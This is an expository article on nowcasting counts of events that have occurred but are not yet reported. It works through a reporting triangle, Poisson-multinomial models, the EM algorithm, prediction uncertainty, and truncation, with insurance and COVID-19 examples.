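# Nowcasting events that have occurred but are not yet reported

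## Events, reports and the gap between them

Nowcasting under reporting delay is a family of statistical methods for estimating how many events have happened when only some have been reported. Reports of hospital admissions, deaths, insurance claims and product failures take time to arrive, so counts for the most recent days are nearly always too low. An analyst who knows how long past reports took to arrive can estimate the final counts from the reports received so far.

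Insurers faced this problem first. If a driver damages a car in December and files the claim in March, the insurer spends those months owing money for an accident it doesn't know about. Verbelen, Antonio and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling the occurrence of events subject to a reporting delay*, point out that financial regulations oblige insurers to hold reserves against such claims, which actuaries call "incurred but not reported". Manufacturers face the same gap between a product's failure and the warranty claim, and registry offices face it between a death and its registration. In disease surveillance, the delay depends heavily on the disease. Tariq, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Nowcast-It*, put it at several days for influenza and Ebola, months for tuberculosis and years for AIDS.

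### One admission, two dates

A patient might enter hospital on a Monday with a serious infection. The hospital notifies the local health department, which passes the case to the state, and the state forwards it to a national institute, which has it on file by Wednesday. Notifications in Germany took this route in 2011, during the large outbreak of a dangerous strain of *E. coli* studied in Höhle and an der Heiden's *Bayesian Nowcasting during the STEC O104:H4 Outbreak in Germany, 2011*.

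Suppose a patient is admitted to hospital on Monday and the admission enters the national records on Wednesday. The **occurrence date** (t) is the day the event happened, here Monday. The **report date** is the day it entered the records, here Wednesday. The **delay** (d) is the report date minus the occurrence date, here two days. **Now** (T) is the date of the estimate. If now is Tuesday, the patient has been admitted but is not yet counted in the national figures.

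The **eventual count** (N) for Monday is the number of Monday's admissions that will be on record once all the reports are in. The **unreported count** is the eventual count minus the reports received so far. A **nowcast** is an estimate of the eventual count made before all the reports are in. It is best given as a probability distribution because the office doesn't know the unreported count, though it can be sure of the reports it holds unless it later withdraws some.

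Terminology varies between fields. Epidemiologists often call the occurrence date the "reference date", and Verbelen and colleagues list other names for the occurrence and its report, such as "primary and secondary events" and "initiating and consequent events".

The occurrence date is partly a matter of choice. Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*, describe German counts of COVID-19 hospital patients that were organised by date of positive test rather than date of admission. The delay in that series therefore included the time from test to hospital as well as the time from hospital to report, and the counts sometimes took weeks or months to settle. Some events cannot be assigned to a day because the date is missing. In the 2011 outbreak, 169 of the 827 confirmed patients with the severe kidney complication had no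 hospitalisation date on file.

The count for a given day keeps growing, so a figure means little without the date it was looked up. A **data version** is the records as they stood on a given date. *Quantifying, Understanding, and Correcting for Delays in Routine Dengue Case Reporting* gives a hypothetical example in which the count of dengue cases for one week is 90 a week later, 95 after five weeks, 100 after ten weeks, and still 100 in the next year's review. In practice, analysts treat a count that has stopped changing as the eventual count. The **maximum delay** (D) is the delay after which they treat a count as complete.

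Reporting delays can be measured only if someone keeps old versions of the data. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (Razakason, Racek and colleagues, 2026) studies delays in a widely used database of armed conflict. Each ACLED record has a timestamp, but it changes whenever an editor alters any field, so it does not preserve the date the event was first entered. The researchers therefore downloaded a copy every Sunday for eleven months and compared each copy with the one before. The 30 June copy listed 445 events in Africa for the week beginning 17 June 2024, and the 24 December copy listed 870.

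### The reporting triangle

The following example uses invented counts of hospital admissions in one region over five days. The current time is the end of day 5, and the maximum reporting delay is two days.

| Day of admission (t) | Reports at delay 0 | Reports at delay 1 | Reports at delay 2 | Received by day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 34 | 18 | 100 |
| 2 | 62 | 33 | 25 | 120 |
| 3 | 40 | 23 | 17 | 80 |
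| 4 | 50 | 30 | not yet known | 80 |
| 5 | 45 | not yet known | not yet known | 45 |

Each row covers the admissions of one day. Of the patients admitted on day 1, 48 were reported by that evening, 34 more on day 2 and the last 18 on day 3. No report takes longer than two days, so the counts for days 1, 2 and 3 are final. The count for day 4 is still missing the reports that will arrive on day 6, and the count for day 5 is missing those that will arrive on days 6 and 7.

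This layout, with occurrence dates as rows, delays as columns and an empty lower right corner, is called the **reporting triangle**, or "run-off triangle" among actuaries. The name is used even when the filled part is a trapezoid, as it is here with five rows and three columns. Reports that came in on the same calendar day lie along a diagonal. On day 5, 45 reports came in for that day's admissions, 30 for day 4's and 17 for day 3's. Nowcasting means estimating the three missing cells, and with them the eventual counts for days 4 and 5.

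### A fall that may not exist

The totals in the right-hand column (100, 120, 80, 80 and 45) are not directly comparable, because reports for later days have had less time to arrive. They show admissions falling by more than half from the peak, but the day 5 total includes only reports made that evening. The first column compares the days fairly, since it counts only first-evening reports (48, 62, 40, 50 and 45). On that measure day 5 is ahead of day 3, which finished with 80. The 45 reports so far are not enough to tell whether admissions fell a little on day 5 or not at all.

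The effect comes back with every data version. Here are the same admissions as an analyst would have seen them on three successive evenings.

| Now | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 3 | 100 | 95 | 40 | | |
| Day 4 | 100 | 120 | 63 | 50 | |
| Day 5 | 100 | 120 | 80 | 80 | 45 |

On day 3 the figures were 100, 95 and 40, so admissions seemed to have been falling from the start. They had actually risen from 100 to 120 on day 2, so the early figures were wrong about both the direction and the size of the change.

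In 2020, Sweden's Public Health Agency listed COVID-19 deaths by date of death and warned that more would be added. It ended its seven-day average ten days before the latest date, but deaths were still being added for longer than ten days. *Nowcasting COVID-19 Statistics Reported with Delay* (Altmejd, Rocklöv and Wallin, 2023) draws on the agency's figures, which its authors had saved every day since early in the pandemic. At the press conference of 8 May, the average line ended on 28 April, a day with 69 known deaths. The count for that day later rose to 83. At the height of the first wave, deaths at first seemed to level out at about 60 a day, but the final figure was close to 120.

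In the autumn, deaths again appeared to have peaked and begun to fall, this time from 27 October in the data published on the 30th. Our World in Data's *Why do COVID-19 deaths in Sweden's official data always appear to decrease?* (2020) shows that in the version of 12 November, deaths over the same days had risen steadily. On 18 November the state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, told a newspaper that deaths were not suddenly going up from 20 a day to 40 or 50. The agency's later data put that day's deaths at 49, according to The Local's *Fact check*. The agency had long said that its recent counts were incomplete, but it misjudged how incomplete they were.

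One way to avoid the false fall is to count events by report date. In the invented data, 91 reports arrived on day 3, 98 on day 4 and 92 on day 5. This series is nearly flat, and late reports will never revise it. Our World in Data charted Swedish deaths by report date. But the series mixes events from different days: 17 of the 92 reports on day 5 concern people who had entered hospital on day 3. A real turn in admissions therefore appears late and blurred, and a public holiday at the reporting office looks like a dip in illness.

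Another way is to leave off the last few days, which here would mean showing only 100, 120 and 80 and omitting days 4 and 5. Mellor, Tang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance* that leaving off recent days adds delay, counting by report date adds bias, and nowcasting adds uncertainty. Health agencies in the United States, the Netherlands, Germany and Britain nowcast some of their series, but Johnson and colleagues judge that these are still exceptions and that most offices either publish the uncorrected counts or shorten the series.

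### Other things called nowcasting

Forecasting concerns events that have not happened yet. In the triangle, estimating admissions on day 6 would be forecasting. Estimating the missing admissions of day 5 is nowcasting, because those patients are already in hospital, even though their reports will arrive in the future. Wilsens, Antonio and Claeskens (2025) make the same distinction in *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting*. Usage is looser in practice. The American project behind *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (2026) collects weekly predictions for dates from 31 days before the nowcast date to 10 days after it, and calls them all "nowcasts" for simplicity.

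The word "nowcasting" combines "now" and "forecasting". It came from meteorology, where it still means predicting the weather a few hours ahead from current observations, for example by extending the movement of rain across successive radar images. It was in use by 1977, when it appeared in the title of Scofield and Weiss's *A report on the Chesapeake Bay Region Nowcasting experiment*, although the Royal Meteorological Society's *Nowcasting* credits Keith Browning with coining it in 1981. Economists also adopted the word. Banbura, Giannone and Reichlin (2010) remark in *Nowcasting* that economists have to forecast the present and even the recent past, while weather forecasters at least know today's weather. Höhle and an der Heiden trace the word's use in public health to a 2011 paper by Donker and colleagues on the 2009 influenza pandemic.

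Economic nowcasting shares a name with the reporting problem but relies on a different kind of evidence. Statistical offices publish gross domestic product (GDP) well after the quarter it describes, so economists infer it from series that come out sooner, such as jobless figures and industrial orders, using the past relation between those series and GDP. The triangle contains a partial count of the admissions themselves, which is a minimum for the final count, so day 5 had at least 45 admissions.

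Some events are never recorded. A person who has dengue but never sees a doctor has no report date, so even a well-estimated delay distribution cannot account for that case. The eventual count includes only recorded events and can be well below the number that occurred. Razakason and colleagues therefore treat omitted events as a separate error from late ones. Estimating the number of omitted events requires outside evidence, such as a survey or a second register.

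### Three distributions

Turning a partial count into a nowcast requires an assumption about how events and reports vary by chance. Most nowcasting models use one or more of three standard distributions for this.

The Poisson distribution describes how many events fall in a fixed period when they happen independently at a given average rate. Its only parameter is its mean, which is also its variance. A region that averages 100 admissions a day will therefore commonly see daily counts about 10 above or below that, because the standard deviation is the square root of 100.

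The binomial distribution describes how many of a fixed number of trials succeed when each has the same chance of success, such as the number of heads in ten coin tosses. Unlike a Poisson count, a binomial count cannot exceed the number of trials.

Estimating events from reports is a binomial problem in which the number of successes (reports) is known and the number of trials (events) is not. Altmejd and colleagues give an example in which every death has a 10 per cent chance of being reported on the first day and, failing that, a 5 per cent chance on the second. Twenty reports arrive on each day. With only these 40 deaths on record, the most probable total is 275, but with 95 per cent probability the true number lies between 207 and 368.

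The multinomial distribution extends the binomial to more than two outcomes. If you throw a die 60 times, the numbers of ones, twos and so on up to sixes together follow a multinomial distribution, and the six counts must add up to 60. In the triangle, the 100 patients of day 1 correspond to the throws and the three delays to the outcomes, which occurred 48, 34 and 18 times. Verbelen and colleagues use a Poisson distribution for the number of events on each day and a multinomial for how those events spread over the delays.

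## The Poisson model of occurrence and the multinomial model of reporting

The invented triangle has twelve filled cells and three empty ones. To estimate the empty cells, an analyst needs a rule that connects them to the filled ones. The usual rule is based on two assumptions, one about how many events happen and one about how long they take to be reported.

### Two assumptions

We assume that the eventual count N for a given day follows a Poisson distribution whose mean is the **occurrence rate** (λ), the number of events expected that day. The rate can vary from day to day, for example rising as an epidemic grows or dropping on a quiet Sunday.

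Each event's delay is drawn independently from the **delay distribution**, p. With a maximum delay of two days, p consists of three probabilities that add up to 1: p₀ that the report arrives on the day of the event, p₁ one day later and p₂ two days later. Given the eventual count, the numbers of reports at each delay follow a multinomial distribution. The **share reported**, F(d), is the sum of the probabilities up to delay d. If p is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), then F(0) is 0.5, F(1) is 0.8 and F(2) is 1.

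*Modeling the occurrence of events subject to a reporting delay via an EM algorithm* (Verbelen, Antonio and colleagues, 2021), the final version of their 2019 paper, adds the condition that the reporting probabilities must not depend on how many events occurred that day. This condition fails if an overwhelmed hospital falls behind with its paperwork. A coach crash that brings in thirty patients at once violates the Poisson assumption instead, because Poisson events happen independently of one another. The model is fairly old. Verbelen and colleagues cite a continuous-time version that Kalbfleisch and Lawless used in 1989 for AIDS cases caused by blood transfusions.

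### Multiplying the two formulas

The Poisson probability of exactly n events is

exp(−λ) × λⁿ / n!

where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The multinomial probability that these n events split into a reports at delay 0, b at delay 1 and c at delay 2 is

n! / (a! b! c!) × p₀ᵃ p₁ᵇ p₂ᶜ

The probability of seeing a whole row of the triangle is the product of the two:

exp(−λ) × λⁿ / n! × n! / (a! b! c!) × p₀ᵃ p₁ᵇ p₂ᶜ

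The two n! cancel. Because n is a + b + c, λⁿ is the same as λᵃ λᵇ λᶜ, and each power of λ can join the matching power of p to give (λp₀)ᵃ (λp₁)ᵇ (λp₂)ᶜ. Because the three probabilities add up to 1, exp(−λ) is the same as exp(−λp₀) × exp(−λp₁) × exp(−λp₂). Regrouping gives

[exp(−λp₀) (λp₀)ᵃ / a!] × [exp(−λp₁) (λp₁)ᵇ / b!] × [exp(−λp₂) (λp₂)ᶜ / c!]

Each bracket is a Poisson probability with mean λp₀, λp₁ or λp₂. Because the joint probability is the product of these terms, one per count, the cells of a row are independent Poisson counts. The same algebra works for any number of delays. Statisticians call this result the thinning property of the Poisson distribution.

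We can check this with day 1 of the triangle, which has 48, 34 and 18 reports. If the rate is 100 and p is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the Poisson probability of 100 admissions is 0.0399 and the multinomial probability of this split is 0.0062, so their product is 0.00025. The three separate Poisson probabilities, with means of 50, 30 and 20, are 0.0552, 0.0529 and 0.0844, and their product is also 0.00025.

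### Early reports do not predict late ones

Suppose the office knows that the rate for day 5 is 100 and that half of all reports arrive on the first evening. It expects 50 reports that evening and receives 45. How many reports are still to come?

The expected number of unreported events is 50, and it would still be 50 if the office had received 30 reports or 60. Once the rate is known, the reported count gives no information about the unreported count. It would therefore be wrong to answer 45 because the reports so far should be about half of the total, or 55 because five of the expected first-evening reports seem to be running late.

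A low first count suggests a small total, which would mean fewer reports to come, but for any fixed total, fewer early reports leave more late ones. Under the Poisson assumption, these two effects cancel exactly. For a fixed total N, the covariance between reported and unreported counts is −N × F × (1−F), where F is the probability that an event has already been reported. Over many days this averages −λ × F × (1−F), where λ is the mean of N. Day-to-day variation in N adds a positive covariance of F × (1−F) times the variance of N. The two terms sum to zero only if that variance equals λ, as it does for a Poisson count.

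In practice the rate is unknown, and the reports are evidence about it. If day 5's 45 reports are the only evidence, the natural estimate of the rate is 45 / 0.5 = 90. The nowcast for the day is then 90, made up of 45 admissions already reported and 45 still expected to be reported. One more report would raise the nowcast by two, because it would add one to the reported admissions and one to the estimate of unreported admissions. If the rate were known, one more report would raise the nowcast by only one.

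### Solving the triangle

The same division works for every row once the analyst knows the share reported, and the analyst can estimate that share from the triangle by starting with the longest delay.

All 300 admissions from days 1, 2 and 3 have been reported. Of these, 60 took two days to reach the records, so p₂ is 60/300, or 0.2, and the share reported within one day is 0.8. One day after day 4, 80 of its admissions have been reported, which gives an estimate of 80 / 0.8 = 100 admissions for that day.

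Including the estimate for day 4, days 1 to 4 had 400 admissions, of which 120 were reported at a delay of one day, so p₁ is 120 / 400 = 0.3. That leaves 0.5 for p₀, so the estimate for day 5 is 45 / 0.5 = 90 admissions. As a check, there are 245 reports in the first column and an estimated 490 admissions over the five days, which again gives 0.5.

| Day of admission | Delay 0 | Delay 1 | Delay 2 | Estimated eventual count |
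|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 34 | 18 | 100 |
| 2 | 62 | 33 | 25 | 120 |
| 3 | 40 | 23 | 17 | 80 |
| 4 | 50 | 30 | *20* | 100 |
| 5 | 45 | *27* | *18* | 90 |

The italic cells are estimates. With them included, the counts no longer appear to fall from 120 to 45, but follow a much gentler decline, from 120 to 80, 100 and 90. The table also shows that 47 of the missing reports should arrive on day 6 and 18 on day 7. An insurer could use such a schedule to staff its claims desk. Actuaries get the same numbers with the chain ladder method.

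### Likelihood

The solution above is also the maximum likelihood estimate. The likelihood of a set of parameter values is the probability of the observed data given those values, and the estimate is the set with the highest likelihood. If the share reported for day 5 is 0.5, the probability of receiving 45 reports is 0.016 at a rate of 70, 0.059 at a rate of 90 and 0.008 at a rate of 120. The likelihood peaks at 90, where the expected number of reports equals the number received.

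For the whole triangle, the cells are independent, so the likelihood is the product of the twelve Poisson probabilities. Analysts work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. Apart from a constant, each filled cell contributes

count × log(λp) − λp

For a single day, setting the derivative of this sum with respect to λ to zero gives λ × F = reports received. For each delay, the corresponding condition is that the expected and observed column totals are equal over the filled cells. The backward solution satisfies both sets of conditions.

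The estimates depend on each other, however. Estimating the rate for day 5 requires the share reported, and estimating that share requires the rates for recent days. In the small triangle, the estimates can be calculated one after another. This is no longer possible when the rate depends on the season and the weekday, and the delay depends on holidays. Estimation would be much easier with a complete table, because the likelihood would split into one part containing only the rates and another containing only the delays.

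### The expectation-maximisation algorithm

The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which Dempster, Laird and Rubin described in 1977, uses that split. It fills the empty cells with their expected values, fits the rates and delays as if the table were complete, and repeats both steps with the new estimates.

The iteration needs starting values. For the triangle, we can use the reports received so far (100, 120, 80, 80 and 45) as the rates and the column shares as the delay distribution. The columns hold 245, 120 and 60 of the 425 reports, which gives shares of (0.576, 0.282, 0.141). These shares overstate short delays because the long-delay reports for the latest days have not yet arrived.

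The expectation step fills each empty cell with λp. Day 4 at delay 2 gets 80 × 0.141 = 11.3. Day 5 gets 45 × 0.282 = 12.7 at delay 1 and 45 × 0.141 = 6.4 at delay 2. The independence result justifies using λp because, with the rate held fixed, the reports received do not change the expected counts in the empty cells.

The maximisation step sets each day's rate to its completed row total, now 91.3 for day 4 and 64.1 for day 5. The completed column totals are 245, 132.7 and 77.6 out of 455.4 admissions, so the new delay distribution is (0.538, 0.291, 0.171). The next pass starts from these rates and this distribution.

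| Pass | p₀ | p₁ | p₂ | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.576 | 0.282 | 0.141 | 80.0 | 45.0 |
| 1 | 0.538 | 0.291 | 0.171 | 91.3 | 64.1 |
| 2 | 0.521 | 0.295 | 0.184 | 95.6 | 74.6 |
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.297 | 0.191 | 97.6 | 80.7 |
| 5 | 0.504 | 0.299 | 0.197 | 99.2 | 86.6 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 99.9 | 89.7 |

The values approach the solution found by hand, where another pass changes nothing. Day 5 has 45 reports, the expected unreported count is 90 × 0.5 = 45, and the completed total is again 90. Dempster and colleagues proved that no pass can lower the likelihood of the observed data, provided the maximisation step finds the maximum.

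The EM algorithm is unnecessary for a triangle this small. Verbelen and colleagues show that it converges on the first pass if it starts from the chain ladder estimates. It becomes useful when rates and delays depend on many other variables, because each maximisation step is then two ordinary regressions that standard software can run.

### How uncertain is the estimate for day 5?

The nowcast of 90 has three sources of error, and many published intervals allow for only some of them.

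Even if the office knew λ and p exactly, its estimate would still have some error due to chance. The 45 reports already received are certain, but the unreported count is Poisson with a mean of 90 × 0.5 = 45, so its standard deviation is √45, or about 6.7.

The office has to estimate λ, though, and suppose it does so from that day's reports alone. Write R for the reported count and U for the unreported one. The nowcast is R/F and the truth is R + U, so the error is

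R × (1−F)/F − U

R and U are independent, with variances λF and λ(1−F). The variance of the error is therefore λ(1−F)²/F + λ(1−F), which simplifies to λ(1−F)/F. On day 5 F is one half, so the error is R − U. Each count has a variance of 45, so the variance of the error is 90 and the standard error is 9.5.

Estimates become much less precise for the most recent dates, which have the fewest reports. For a rate of 90, the formula gives a standard error of 4.7 with 80 per cent of reports in and 28 with 10 per cent in.

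The delay distribution is also estimated. The value of 0.5 for F(0) is the product of two observed proportions. Of the 300 reports for days 1 to 3, 240 arrived within a day, which is 0.8. Of the 320 reports for days 1 to 4 that arrived within a day, 200 came on the first evening, which is 0.625. The sampling error is about 2.9 per cent of the first proportion, 4.3 per cent of the second and 5.2 per cent of their product, which adds an error of 4.7 admissions to a nowcast of 90. Combining this with the error of 9.5 gives the square root of 90 + 22, about 10.6.

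A **prediction interval** is a range meant to contain the eventual count with a stated probability. For day 5, a rough 95 per cent interval is 90 plus or minus twice 10.6, or about 69 to 111. This range includes both day 4's estimate of 100 and day 3's final count of 80, so even if the model is exactly right, five days of data are not enough to tell whether admissions rose or fell on day 5.

If admissions follow a weekly pattern or a smooth trend, an analyst can estimate the rate λ more precisely by combining reports from many days. The standard error then falls from 9.5 towards 6.7, but the improvement depends on the pattern being real.

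### More variation than the Poisson distribution allows

Real counts usually vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts, because infections come in clusters and one storm can damage a thousand roofs. Statisticians call this extra variation **overdispersion**. Ignoring it does little harm when the model estimates a separate rate for each day, because the estimated rates vary along with the counts. When the model makes the daily rates follow a trend or a seasonal pattern, ignoring overdispersion makes the prediction intervals too narrow.

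The usual remedy is the negative binomial distribution. It can arise when the rate varies randomly from day to day, following a gamma distribution (a skewed distribution on the positive numbers), and each day's count is Poisson with that day's rate. If the mean is μ, the variance is μ + μ²/φ, so a smaller φ means more scatter. With a mean of 100 and a φ of 25, the variance is 100 + 400 = 500, and the standard deviation is about 22, compared with 10 for a Poisson count with the same mean.

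This changes the result about early and late reports. The variance of N now exceeds its mean, so the two effects no longer cancel and the reported and unreported counts rise and fall together. After R reports, the expected rate is

(φ + R) / (φ/μ + F)

With 45 reports on the first evening, this comes to 70 / 0.75 = 93.3, and the expected unreported count is 46.7. With 30 reports it would be 36.7, and with 60 it would be 56.7. Each extra report raises the expected unreported count by two thirds of an event, compared with zero if the rate were known and one if it were estimated from the day's reports alone. With 45 reports, the standard deviation of the unreported count is 8.8, compared with 7.1 for a rate known to be 100 and 9.5 for a rate estimated from those reports alone.

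Verbelen and colleagues note that dropping the Poisson assumption is feasible but might complicate the expectation step, which relies on thinning. In the example, the value for the empty cells would then depend on the reports received as well as on the fitted mean. Badescu, Chen and colleagues (2019) modelled the claim rate as a random process. In their model, the reported and the unreported claims each follow a mixture of negative binomial distributions, with formulas that an insurer can compute directly.

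The multinomial assumption can fail in a similar way. If a clerk enters a week's forms in one sitting, their delays are not independent, and the delay counts vary more than the multinomial distribution allows. Using a negative binomial distribution for the daily totals does not correct for this.

### A test on liability claims

Verbelen and colleagues tested the method on a European insurer's liability policies for private individuals, using records from January 2000 to August 2009. They treated 31 August 2004 as the present, hid everything reported later, and estimated how many claims had occurred but were not yet reported. They could then check the estimate against the hidden records.

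They modelled the occurrence rate as the insurer's exposure (the amount of cover in force) multiplied by effects for the month, the weekday and the day of the month, with extra terms for 31 December and 1 January. They split the delay into two parts, the week in which a report arrives and the day within that week. Reports rarely arrived at weekends, and only three arrived on a Sunday in the whole training period.

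By August 2009 the insurer knew of 176,671 claims from the test period. It had received 174,624 of them by the chosen date, which left 2,047 unreported. The model's estimate was 2,055.8, an error of less than half a per cent.

The paper gives the 95 per cent prediction interval as 1,697 to 2,145, but the lower limit is almost certainly a misprint for 1,967. A Poisson count with a mean of 2,055.8 has a standard deviation of 45, which gives a range of 1,967 to 2,145 and matches the printed upper limit exactly. The interval therefore treats the fitted rates and delays as the true ones, as does the figure of 6.7 for day 5. Allowing for error in those estimates, or for overdispersion, would have widened it.

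A separate model of occurrence can uncover calendar effects. In the fitted model, expected claims differed by about 42 per cent between June, the busiest month, and December, the quietest. New Year's Day had on average 135 per cent more claims than other days, and New Year's Eve 112 per cent more. Claims also clustered on the 1st and 15th of each month, and these claims had longer reporting delays. The researchers attribute this to people who report an accident weeks or months later, do not remember the exact date and give a round one. If so, some of the apparent pattern in occurrence comes from the reporting.

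One close estimate could be luck, so they repeated the exercise for evaluation dates from 31 August 2003 to 31 August 2004, refitting the model each time. The estimates followed the seasonal rise and fall quite well but missed much of the jump at the end of the year, when the insurer's offices were closed and claims went unreported. Adding holidays to the model of delays clearly improved the estimates for those weeks.

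The comparison with simpler methods was closer than the headline figure suggests. A chain ladder on yearly totals performed well overall, although it could not predict the number of reports on a particular day and its weekly pattern was slightly misaligned. A finer chain ladder, meant to capture the weekly pattern, performed much worse.

They also fitted the triangle's cells directly, without separate models for occurrence and delay. With calendar effects for the occurrence date, the model did not fit the data closely enough. With a free parameter for every occurrence date, its predictions were erratic. On Sunday 11 January 2004 it predicted 96,995 unreported claims, because a claim had occurred and reached the insurer that same day, and Sunday reports were extremely rare. When λ is estimated from a single day's reports, dividing even one report by a tiny share reported gives an enormous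 rate. Their preferred model avoided this by estimating the rate from the calendar and the exposure.

### Machine learning inside the algorithm

The maximisation step in that study used generalised linear models, which are regressions in which the analyst specifies in advance which factors matter and in what form. That becomes impractical with hundreds of factors that may interact. Wilsens and colleagues (2025) kept the Poisson and multinomial assumptions and the expectation step, but replaced the regressions with either neural networks or XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it.

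The replacement removes the algorithm's guarantee that no pass will lower the likelihood, because neural networks and XGBoost do not reliably find the maximum in each step. When the researchers trained a new model on every pass, the likelihood rose and fell without settling. For XGBoost, they solved this by keeping the old trees and adding a few new ones on each pass. For the neural networks, they started each pass from the previous pass's weights, which reduced the swings but did not remove them.

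The researchers compared the three approaches on simulated data with delays of up to ten days. They generated 100 datasets of 10,000 observations each with only linear effects, and another 100 that also had non-linear effects. Because the data were simulated, they could compare the estimates with the true rates and delays. XGBoost came closest in both settings, which is surprising for the linear one because the regression had the correct form. In the linear setting, the regression scored better on only the reports available at the time of the estimate, but XGBoost scored better once the researchers included the reports still to come.

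In the simulation, the algorithm also filled in too few missing events for the two most recent days. These were the end of one month and the start of the next, and the simulated data included a marker for such days. The marker had no effect on how many events occurred. Counts for the two days were low because most reports were still missing, but the models attributed the low counts to the marker. XGBoost recovered part of the shortfall, and the regression and the neural network recovered none of it. With a flexible model of λ, any feature that distinguishes the latest days can make missing reports look like a real fall in events.

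The researchers then used records of COVID-19 cases in Argentina, with symptom onset as the occurrence date and a maximum delay of 21 days. They trained on 133,157 cases with onset up to 1 October 2021 and tested on 171,384 later ones. The score was the negative log-likelihood, where lower is better.

| Model in the maximisation step | Negative log-likelihood on the test cases |
|---|---|
| Generalised linear model | 566,421 |
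| Neural network | 585,407 |
| XGBoost | 524,863 |

The neural network did worse than the ordinary regression. XGBoost's advantage over the regression was about 0.24 per case, so on average it gave the delay that actually occurred a probability about 27 per cent higher. The comparison tests delays more than counts, because the data covered only people who had COVID-19, so each record was one case and the estimated rates were all close to 1. The later cases also reached the records faster than the training cases had, and all three models put too little probability on short delays.

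Wilsens, Antonio and colleagues (2026) use weather data to explain overdispersion in *Modelling the occurrence and reporting dynamics of weather-related home insurance claims*. They studied 267,618 claims from a Dutch insurer between 2017 and 2022, more than a quarter of which came from two windstorms, on 18 January 2018 and 18 February 2022. A single Poisson rate could not describe such a series, so they let the rate depend on wind, rain, hail and temperature. They also sorted the observations into clear and severe weather and fitted a separate occurrence model to each group.

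A single delay model covered both groups, because the two great storms would have dominated a separate model for severe weather. The model included the time of day at which the weather was worst. Policyholders normally report about a third of Tuesday's claims the same day, but when a hailstorm struck late in the evening on Tuesday 4 June 2019, they reported hardly any until the next day.

Separate weather models helped only when the country was divided into small enough regions. With 90 postal regions, they reduced the mean squared error of the daily national totals from 85 to 51. With the Netherlands as a single area, they raised it from 1,234 to 1,664, because a storm that crosses part of the country is hard to detect in national averages and because very few days counted as severe. The researchers calculated all these scores on a tenth of the homes, which they had kept out of the training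 data. But the training data covered the same days, including both great storms, so the scores don't measure how well the model would handle a new storm.

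## How the observation window limits the estimate

An admission from day 4 is in the triangle only if its report took a day or less, and an admission from day 5 only if its report came the same evening. In general, an event from day t is on record at time T only if its reporting delay is at most T − t. Statisticians call this **right truncation**. Because recent rows contain only quick reports, an analyst who measures delays from the reports on file will underestimate them.

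Truncation is easy to confuse with censoring. A hospital waiting to see how long a patient will stay has a censored duration, because it knows the patient exists and has stayed, say, at least six days. An office that learns of admissions only from reports has truncated data, because it has no record of a patient whose report hasn't arrived. Verbelen and colleagues note that the triangle has both kinds of gap. Day 5's count is censored, because the office knows it is at least 45, while the delays of day 5's patients are truncated.

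*Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) gives the example of a sample of people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Anyone in the sample who fell ill on 20 March died in less than 16 days, and anyone who fell ill on 31 March died in less than 5. The later patients will seem to have died faster even if the disease took the same course in both groups.

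The error from ignoring truncation can be large enough to change policy. Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, cite an estimate of the mean time from infection to symptoms in early 2020, which was 3.49 days without a correction for truncation and 4.69 days with one. To cover 99 per cent of cases, a quarantine would have needed to last 10 days on the uncorrected figures and 14 days on the corrected ones.

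### What goes wrong with the raw shares

One way to estimate the delay distribution is to use each column's share of the reports received, as in the starting values for the EM algorithm. Dividing day 5's 45 reports by the first share, 0.576, gives a nowcast of 78 instead of 90. The same method gives 93 instead of 100 for day 4.

The columns are not comparable, because the first draws on five days of admissions, the second on four and the third on three. With a steady 100 admissions a day and a true distribution of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the first column's share would average 0.58 in a five-day table. In a hundred-day table it would average 0.503, because only two of the hundred days are incomplete. A longer table reduces the error only if the rate is steady. If admissions are growing exponentially, most of them are always recent, so the error remains.

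One remedy is to use only the complete rows. Days 1 to 3 have 150, 90 and 60 reports at the three delays, which gives exactly (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). *Estimation for multistate models subject to reporting delays and incomplete event adjudication* (Buchardt, Furrer and Sandqvist, 2023) discusses this approach, called "back-censoring", for disability insurance. It avoids bias only if the analyst drops a period longer than the longest delay, and it discards the data most useful for estimating recent trends. In the triangle it loses little precision, since the standard error of F(0) is 5.8 per cent of its value with three complete days and 5.2 per cent with day 4's reports included. But an insurer whose slowest claims take five years to be reported would have to discard the most recent five years of records.

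Ignoring truncation sometimes does no visible harm. For the German *E. coli* outbreak, Höhle and an der Heiden compared two otherwise similar models, one that corrected for truncation and one that didn't. Their error scores were 1.77 and 1.79 (lower is better), and the uncorrected model did better for the most recent days. Reporting had sped up during the outbreak, so the uncorrected model's bias towards short delays happened to be in the same direction as the real change. When the researchers simulated the same outbreak with constant delays, the corrected model did better at every distance from the present.

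### Working backwards from the longest delay

The statistician Jerald Lawless set out the standard correction in 1994. Its building block is the probability that a report took exactly d days, given that it took at most d:

g(d) = p_d / F(d)

Statisticians call g the reverse-time hazard. To estimate g at delay d, the analyst uses only reports with a delay of d or less from days that are at least d days old. All of these reports have had time to arrive, so truncation cannot bias their proportions.

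In the triangle, days 1 to 3 give g(2) = 60/300 = 0.2. Days 1 to 4 have 320 reports that took a day or less, of which 120 took exactly one, so g(1) = 120/320 = 0.375. F(1) is therefore 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and F(0) is (1 − 0.375) × 0.8 = 0.5. With more delays the chain is longer:

F(d) = (1 − g(d+1)) × (1 − g(d+2)) × … × (1 − g(D))

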